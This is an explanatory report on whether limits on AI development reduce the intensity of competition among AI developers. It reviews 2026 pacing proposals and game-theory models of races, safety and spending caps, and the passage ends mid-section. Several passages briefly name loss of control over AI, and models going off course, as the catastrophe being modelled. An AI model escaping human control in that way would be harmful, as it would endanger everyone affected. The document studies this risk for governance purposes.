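# Do limits on how AI is developed reduce the intensity of AI races?

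## What is being limited, and what counts as a less intense race

An AI race is a competition among AI developers, or among the countries they work in, to build more capable systems before their rivals do. In late 2026 the front-runners are American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind. The usual worry is that a developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether a new system is safe. Researchers, campaigners and lately the companies themselves have therefore proposed limits on how anyone may build or release AI. It is an open question whether such limits make the competition less intense or only move it elsewhere.

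A practice limit is a rule or pledge that forbids or caps one way of developing or deploying AI but leaves other ways open. Neither a ban on all AI work nor a general duty to be careful would count. The open alternatives matter because a company barred from one practice still has its engineers, its money and its reasons for wanting to win.

### Five kinds of limit

A training run is the process of fitting a model to data. A cap can limit the run's size, usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, or it can limit the run's results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a cap on results in November 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants developers to agree on thresholds that none will cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.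 The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no number or starting date.

Other limits apply earlier, to hardware. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, such as Nvidia's, to hold back Chinese AI. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed going much further. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that for perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and produce only chips suited to inference (running existing models).

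Limits on using AI for AI research target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. One version is a waiting period. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Limits on release restrict who gets the product without restricting its development. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers its security model GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has approved. Limits can also be temporary halts, such as when OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Indian Express.

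These limits also differ in two other ways. An input limit caps a resource used in development, such as compute, while an outcome limit caps the result, such as capability or risk. A limit may also bind one company or be a common rule for every competitor. Input limits are popular because regulators can measure them and rivals can agree on them, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, judges them "fairly easy to game". Outcome limits are also hard to enforce. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company can evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on computers that no auditor is watching, so inspectors need to know what all of a company's chips are doing even when the rule does not mention chips.

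### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

Public argument about such limits grew rapidly in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories had not explained how to verify the pause.

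The letter's request was narrower than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. They hoped laboratories would use the freed effort to make existing systems safer and more reliable. So the first well-known proposal for a practice limit relied on redirection, the movement of competitive effort from a limited activity to one that is still permitted, and on the assumption that the effort would go somewhere harmless.

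No pause followed the letter. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, did not sign it. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and overlooked present misuse.

Three years later, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), including Amodei and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. The statement sets no threshold or date for using these tools, and not all signatories are convinced that pacing would help. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international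 coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who signed although he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it.

### Why one developer finds it hard to slow alone

The employees said they turned to governments because each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A game with two developers, A and B, shows how that pressure can arise even when both would prefer a slower race. The numbers in it are illustrative.

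Suppose two developers are competing to build a powerful AI system. The first to succeed wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but their haste creates a 40% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30. If both slow down, the risk falls to 10% and each can expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. If only one slows down, the risk is 30%, and the one still racing has a 90% chance of winning if there is no disaster. The racer can then expect 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63, and the other can expect 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7.

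| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| **A races** | A 63, B 7 | A 30, B 30 |

If B slows, A gets 63 by racing and 45 by slowing. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 7 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 30 each, even though they would get 45 each if both slowed.

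A common rule can change the outcome if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. In the table, A gains 18 points by racing if its rival is slow and 23 if its rival is fast. A penalty of 20 that is sure to be applied would therefore keep both developers slow once they are slow, but it would not make either of them slow down first. A penalty above 23 would do both. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed 46, which is why the demand that a pause be verifiable mattered.

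The trap also depends on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. If the loser instead gets 60 when the race ends without disaster, perhaps because everyone benefits from the new technology, two slow developers can expect 72 each. A developer who races against a slow rival can expect only about 67, so slowing is then the best reply to a slow rival. Racing is still the best reply to a fast rival, with an expected payoff of 48 compared with about 45 for slowing. How hard it is to slow alone therefore depends partly on how much the competitors think they would lose by coming second.

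The evidence about real companies is mostly testimony. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists the obstacles to a slowdown: domestic and foreign rivals, the profit motive, stock-market flotations and a White House intent on staying ahead of China. People who work under these pressures are well placed to describe them, but they also have an interest in blaming competition for their own choices. OpenAI halted a training run on its own for two weeks, so a company can slow down alone for at least that long.

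### Measuring the intensity of a race

Race intensity is how hard rivals push to be first. It has several components, which need not move together.

Speed is the easiest aspect of a race to observe. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company may be moving faster internally than its score suggests.

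Spending can also be observed, though less exactly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts commitments to buy compute at about $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI.

Outsiders know very little about the share of effort that goes to safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example of what a verified disclosure might look like, with 64% of a company's compute going to capabilities research and 4% to other research. In the paper's slower scenario, capabilities research falls to 19% of compute, other research rises to 11%, and service to customers grows from 19% to 51%. The components of race intensity can therefore move in different directions.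 The company advances more slowly and does more safety work, but it need not buy fewer chips, and it has far more capacity to compete for customers.

The risk that developers accept is even harder to measure. The Indian Express reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the danger that its models go badly off course from "very low" to "low". That could mean that the company tolerates more danger than before, that its models have become more capable, or that it has learned more about them. The rating is relevant to race intensity only when combined with the fact that Anthropic kept releasing models afterward.

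How close rivals are is more a condition of the race than a form of effort. A narrow gap gives both sides a reason to work harder, but two developers can also be close because both are working less hard.

A race can ease by one measure while intensifying by another, as happened in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to more safety effort by promising outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Releases then sped up. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally in a Hindi newspaper, counts 12 new proprietary models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, out of 44 for the year to that date. That is about two a week, compared with 0.8 a week over the preceding nine months. The tally includes small, cheap models, and some of the 12 may have finished training before the September promises. Amodei had also said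 that pacing does not mean halting training. The faster releases therefore don't show that the promises were empty, but judging the race by the promises alone or the releases alone would have been misleading.

### How close the leaders are

The top models have almost no gap between them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, and OpenAI's best public model has the same score, according to Parekh. The gap was already small two months earlier, when OpenAI's leading model scored 166 and Anthropic's scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 in October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call this Google's closest approach to the frontier since February, and Google has since released a stronger model.

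The ranking depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leaders tie at 62 if Fable runs one setting lower. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google first in mid-November with 1526 points, Meta next among the companies with 1511 and Anthropic third with 1507. OpenAI has no model in that top ten. The best Chinese model has 1487, 39 points behind Google. Under the Elo formula behind such ratings, that gap means voters would prefer Google's answer about 56% of the time.

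Estimates of the Chinese lag vary more. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a difference of 3% on one benchmark in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Benchmark gaps like this probably understate the lag, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download, as with many Chinese ones) tune them harder to the tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lag at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American models and methods. A six-month halt in America alone would erase nearly all of a six-to-seven-month lead if China kept its pace. But China's pace depends partly on learning from American work, so an American slowdown would probably slow China as well.

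### Three possible effects of a limit

A limit can reduce the intensity of a race, redirect it or intensify it. If a cap on training compute that applies to all the companies reduces the intensity, spending on large training runs falls and other capability work doesn't grow to replace it. Capability rises more slowly at every company, safety work makes up at least as large a share of their work as before, and nothing dramatic happens when the cap ends.

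Under redirection, training runs still shrink, so a regulator who looked only at training runs would report success. The signs of redirection are more researchers working on algorithmic progress (improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute), more compute going to inference, and capability scores that stay close to their old trend. Scores sometimes flatten temporarily. Lifland warns that if regulators delay training runs without limiting software research, unused improvements accumulate and then arrive in a burst. This stock of capability gains, which a developer can realise quickly once a limit ends or fails, is called an overhang. Even a rule that made companies devote all their compute to outside customers would leave some room for an overhang, since, as the AI Futures Project concedes, companies could generate training data in advance and human engineers would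 keep making models more efficient.

If a limit intensified the race, total effort would rise above what it would have been without the limit. Companies might rush to finish large training runs before the rule took effect, or cut safety work to make up for lost time. A limit can also narrow the gap between rivals. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and a cap at the same level for everyone would remove much of that advantage. If the weaker side then saw a real chance of winning and spent more, the stronger side might spend more too. This would be a levelling effect, in which competition rises because the limit removed the stronger rival's advantage. A narrower gap alone would not prove that this had happened, because spending or haste would also have to rise.

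All of these signs have to be compared with what would have happened without the limit, which is hard to estimate. Developers and governments tend to adopt limits when capabilities are already accelerating, so a race may speed up after a limit is adopted, but by less than it would have otherwise. A limit can also reduce effort in the first months and then redirect it once engineers have found a way around the limit.

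## Formal models of AI races

Formal models let researchers compare the same AI race with and without a limit on development. A modeller specifies what each developer can choose, what it gains by winning and what causes a disaster, then works out what self-interested developers would do under different rules. Because the results follow from these assumptions, a model can show how a rule might work, but not that real companies have the incentives it describes.

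### Giving up safety to get ahead

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model, which economists still cite, of several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

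A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues work it out for three states of knowledge. When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

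| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly has a better chance of overtaking a rival but a higher risk of ruining a project it would have won anyway. The better chance of overtaking does not shrink as teams join, but the added risk matters less, because with n teams each would have won only one time in n. Equilibrium safety is therefore μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, and it falls as n rises. However, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely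 to win against more rivals.

When every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety for a given level of enmity, e, depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team must set its own safety below s − Δ to overtake. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while staying second is worth s(1 − e). This means the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e without losing its place. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 allows half of all possible precautions, and a lead of 0.1 allows a tenth.

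In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, limits that narrow the gap between rivals can raise the risk of disaster. If a cap on compute, which they did not model, reduced the range of capabilities from 2 to 1, the chance of disaster with two fully informed teams would rise from 42% to 67%. This result depends on the teams choosing once and simultaneously, so neither can slow down, watch what its rival does and respond.

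### When a rule against haste does harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a rule against careless development is worth having. In their model, two developers race through W steps. The first to finish each step gets a small benefit b, and the first to finish the last step gets a much larger prize B. A SAFE developer pays a cost c for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed s, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains. An inspector may also catch it at any step, in which case it gets nothing for that step.

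Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy more successful strategies, with occasional mistakes, rather than calculate the best one. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then repeat their opponent's last move.

When the prize is close and large, the outcome depends on two thresholds. The first determines whether two UNSAFE developers do worse as a pair than two SAFE ones. The UNSAFE pair finishes s times as fast but loses its gains with probability p, so it does worse if s(1 − p) is below 1, or equivalently if p is above 1 − 1/s.

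However, developers imitate whichever behaviour brings more individual success. An UNSAFE developer takes the whole prize from a SAFE rival and, on average, half of it from an UNSAFE one. A SAFE developer gets half against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, an UNSAFE developer's expected prize is therefore three times as large, before accounting for speed (s) and the risk of a setback (p). Safe behaviour spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1, which means p must be above 1 − 1/(3s).

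If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being careful but become careless anyway, so a rule helps. Below 33%, careless development is better for the developers as a group, and a rule against it would suppress innovation worth more than its risk. Han and colleagues call regulation "potentially detrimental" there. When the prize is far away, the benefits of each step count for more and developers usually become careful, though some conditions still favour more risk-taking.

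These thresholds are hard to use because a regulator would have to know both the risk and the speed advantage. At s = 3, for example, a rule helps when the risk is between 67% and 89%. The model also measures welfare as the developers' average payoff, so a disaster that also hurt people outside the race would justify a rule at a lower risk. The thresholds stay the same if developers share one another's setbacks. Researchers later based an experiment with human players on this model.

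### Gan's estimate of what a common rule would add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models a race between three laboratories and measures its length in months. The race spans a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute, x, goes to capability research throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories choose. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, but research becomes ten times as productive over the period because better models help to do it. If T is the length of the period in months, then

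2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

A research share of 50% gives 18 months. Halving the share to 25% adds only four months, for a total of 22, because a slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, might occur. Part of it comes from using a capable model and accumulates month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. Delay therefore exposes the world to existing models for longer but lets knowledge build up before more dangerous ones arrive. The "value of a month" is Gan's term for the net reduction in accumulated hazard from one more month of delay.

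The laboratories also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by a fixed factor, which comes to 2.5 over a year. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with one third of the time if all three are level. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future earnings of all three.

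A laboratory slows down until the value of a month falls to what another month of delay would cost it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for everyone, nobody loses its place by waiting. The only cost is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. For a racing laboratory the threshold is 8.3%, about 33 times as high, for two reasons:

- It bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and the other two bear the rest. Gan calls this the hazard externality. A month of delay must therefore reduce the total hazard three times as much to be worth its cost, which raises the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%.
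- It may lose the prize by waiting, which adds another 7.5 percentage points.

The differences in outcome are large. Gan does not give a length for the third row below, but his formula implies about 37 months.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each bears the full hazard of its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
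| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the difference due to the contest depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making each laboratory bear the full hazard of its own research. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Making laboratories bear the full hazard first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the ignored hazard multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning.

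The research share and the length of the period also depend on the number of laboratories. With two, the research share falls to 11% and the period lasts almost 28 months. With four or five, the share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the period lasts under 15 months. These figures assume that the number of laboratories does not affect total hazard at a given research share. If each new laboratory adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as laboratories join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

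### What Gan assumes

The 18 months are an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the number of companies, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the 40% chance under strict regulation. He assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their compute on research, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce an 18-month race, not that competition does produce one.

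Other inputs are also assumptions, including the growth of compute, the returns to research, the productivity of safety work and the size of the prize, set at half the industry's final value. The main result keeps the same direction under many changes to these inputs. For example, if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule still lengthens it, to 84 months. How much of the improvement each cause explains is more sensitive to the inputs. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

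The calculation fails if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push the laboratories past a 50% research share, and the contest would not be needed to explain it. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so Gan expects the right figure for his model to be higher. But a reader who thinks that even a full-speed takeoff would probably go well has little reason to accept his account of why laboratories race.

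### One laboratory's restraint, published findings and the White House accord

In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three made the same cut. If the laboratory cuts its share to 10% instead, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at the same level.

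If one laboratory holds back slightly, its rivals slow a little when the prize is large compared with what a losing laboratory keeps, and speed up when the prize is small. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary agreement on speed would not hold without enforcement.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work, if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. But a pledge that the firm can reverse next quarter is not credible. Gan's result suggests that rivals might respond only a little even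 if they believed a pledge.

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could gain a head start, and each laboratory's research would speed up the whole industry and raise everyone's risk. Gan shows that each laboratory would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, even with no limit on anyone's research. This contradicts the usual fear that openness speeds up a race.

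The result holds only if laboratories publish all their research immediately. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and keeping any research private restores the reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model does not include. If only American laboratories published, they could race less against one another but help Chinese laboratories catch up.

The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race in Gan's model because each laboratory could still choose how much of its compute to use for research. The audits could still make development safer. Gan tests this by raising the share of compute that every laboratory uses for safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but research rises from 50% to 75% of compute. Safer development gives each laboratory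 less to gain from delay, so it speeds up, which offsets part of the reduction in risk. If the laboratories also followed a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%.

All of the extra research compute in that test is taken from serving customers, whose share of compute falls from 45% to zero. The laboratories in Gan's model can make this shift because they do not take income from customers into account. Real companies need that income to pay for their chips, so they would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

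### When restricting resources makes AI less safe

Gan also holds each laboratory's safety effort fixed unless he changes it himself, so a laboratory under a cap cannot make up lost time by neglecting safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow this by having each firm divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

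Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, and extra resources lower the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Above that number, extra resources raise the chance of catastrophe. A cap on compute would therefore delay AGI, but with few competitors it would also make AGI more dangerous when it arrived. It is an open question whether the number of front-runners today is below the critical number.

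Firms' reason for racing also changes above the critical number. Achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for the firm that does it, but firms race anyway. In the Harris School of Public Policy summary, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This helps explain why executives who warn of disaster keep building the technology. It also explains why they might sincerely ask for regulation, since a common rule would free them from having to rush to keep up with their rivals.

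In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and risk. This suggests that it is better to have fewer competitors, perhaps with extra support so that they can work on safety as well as speed. A publicly supported project that put safety first could also help by making private firms more cautious. Capping everyone's compute without changing the number of firms could do harm when there are only a few leading firms, which is also when a common rule is easiest to negotiate.

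### What changes when rivals can watch each other

In the models so far, developers choose once or follow a fixed rule of behaviour. Real companies can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this at any moment.

In the model, safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below the two firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Once one firm exceeds that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow the further the firm goes past it. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Racing" means that both firms always go at top speed. Under "pacing", a leader that is not too far ahead of safety knowledge waits for its rival to catch up, and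 then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge.

The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

- If the rate is below 0.5, pacing cannot last. Both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the added risk.
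- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing can both last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.
- Above 1, all-out racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

The middle range differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rate is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival will always race, the leader loses about 1.5% of its expected profit by slowing down until the rival catches up. If the rival will pace once the two are level, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. A common rule would then only have to move both firms from racing to pacing, and afterwards they would mostly have their own reasons to follow it.

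Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. A firm can secretly work at top speed for that long and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone can respond. With g at 0.5, a six-month lag gives it a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Pacing fails at any lag when risk is low and survives any lag when risk is high enough. In the middle range, it survives only if the lag is below a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September would shorten it only if rivals learned enough from them to detect a secret acceleration.

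Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because players can do different things with the information. In Armstrong's model, teams use it to decide how many precautions they can drop, and then the race ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use it to respond when a rival accelerates, and the threat of that response keeps both firms slow. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits a continuing race among companies that release models every few weeks.

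Even so, more transparency does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop in time. If detection is too slow, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. They also never stop if each has too little trust that the other ever would. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first destroy an arrangement in which both stop early, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Even faster detection restores the arrangement.

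The same paper quotes Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal was very hard to get. Their answers are consistent with each company being willing to stop if the others did, although an executive gives up nothing by saying so.

Tan's result for high risk is more pessimistic. In his model, two players decide when to deploy a dangerous technology, and a catastrophe harms both of them whoever deploys. Each player suffers the same loss whether it or its rival deploys, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe gives it no reason to let the rival go first. A more serious catastrophe instead widens the range of conditions in which the players deploy despite a negative expected value, which Tan calls the "suicide region". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger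 favours restraint because slowing down can prevent the disaster. The disagreement depends on whether a developer believes that its restraint would change what its rival does.

Whether rivals can monitor each other also affects how dangerous a narrow gap between them is. In Armstrong's model, a small lead forces the winner to drop precautions. In the pacing arrangement, two level firms can stay level indefinitely and safely. A limit that erased a leader's advantage would therefore be dangerous if the firms could not monitor each other or expected each other to race. It could be harmless, or even useful, if each could check that the other was keeping to the limit. Even then, the leader would have a reason to oppose the limit, because it would lose its advantage.

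### Where limited effort can go

These models don't settle whether a limit would redirect the race, because most of them give developers nowhere else to put their effort. Armstrong's teams choose only a level of safety, and Han's developers choose only between SAFE and UNSAFE. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a developer has a single stock of technology that grows as long as the developer keeps working. The developer doesn't decide separately about training runs, new algorithms or inference, so it can only slow all of them together. These models are therefore informative about outcome limits, such as a ceiling on capability that all developers accept, but not about input limits that leave other routes to the same capability open. Economists who study contests in general have more directly modelled caps that let contestants switch to substitute activities.

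Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues go further by letting a firm move resources from safety to speed. Their model captures one harmful response to a cap on total resources, but it does not cover the case where a firm loses access to large training runs and compensates with better methods.

In Gan's model, laboratories can also use compute to serve customers, but this adds nothing to their capability or payoff. His common rule covers all compute used for capability research, including experiments on new methods. That is much broader than a cap on the size of training runs, so the 69 months is not an estimate of such a cap's effect.

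Gan's formula can nevertheless show how much redirection would matter. Take the rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by 12 months, with a research share of 7.7%. Suppose engineers respond with methods that triple what they get from each unit of research compute, compared with what they would have achieved without the rule, and have these methods from the start. The period then lasts about 23 months instead of 30, which removes more than half of the delay. A 6.5-fold gain would cancel the whole delay.

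Gan's strictest rule is much harder to offset with more efficient methods. At a research share of 0.06%, a threefold gain in efficiency would still leave about 60 of the 69 months, and a tenfold gain about 50. But that rule comes close to banning capability research, whereas the slower scenario that Larsen and Dean describe leaves 19% of compute for it. With Gan's other assumptions, a 19% share gives a takeoff period of about 24 months, and methods 2.6 times as efficient would shorten it to 18 again.

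## Contest theory on caps and substitute activities

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend resources they cannot get back to raise their chance of winning a prize. Examples include lobbying for a government licence and racing to invent a product. Economists have studied spending caps in contests since at least the 1990s, at first to learn how limits on campaign donations would work. Their models can show whether a cap would lower the rivals' total spending and where the money might go instead, but not whether it would make AI safer, because the models leave out accidents.

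### How a cap can raise total spending

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, model two lobbyists who want the same political prize. Each decides how much to spend without seeing the other's choice. The higher spender wins, a coin toss settles a tie, and both lose what they spent. Economists call this an all-pay auction.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger rival and 50 to the weaker one. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other could beat it by spending slightly more, so both randomise. In equilibrium, the stronger rival picks an amount between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely, and spends 25 on average. The weaker rival spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks an amount in the same way, so it spends 12.5 on average. Expected total spending is 37.5, and the stronger rival wins 75% of the time.

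Without a cap, the weaker rival often gives up because the stronger one can always outspend it, and this lets the stronger one spend less as well. Under a cap of 24, the weaker rival can guarantee at least a tie by spending 24, and an even chance of a prize worth 50 is worth 25 to it. Both rivals therefore spend 24 every time, and total spending rises from an expected 37.5 to 48. Under a cap of 15, both still spend up to the cap, but the total is only 30. In this example, any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises total spending, any cap below 18.75 reduces it, and a cap between 25 and 50 leaves the expected total unchanged.

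The cap of 24 increases total spending because it levels the contest. The stronger rival's expected profit falls from 50 to 26, while the weaker rival's rises from 0 to 1. Under the cap of 15, their expected profits are 35 and 10, so the stronger rival is worse off than with no cap even though total spending falls.

A cap can also bring in new competitors. Suppose the prize is worth 45 to a third rival. Without a cap, this rival stays out because only the two who value the prize most compete. Under a cap of 14, if all three spend the maximum, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. That chance is worth 15 to the third rival, so it expects to gain by joining. Total spending is then 42, compared with 28 for two rivals under the same cap. Che and Gale suggest that limiting each company's spending on research and development could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner.

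But the levelling effect occurs only when the gap between the rivals is the right size. In the table below, the prize is always worth 100 to the stronger rival.

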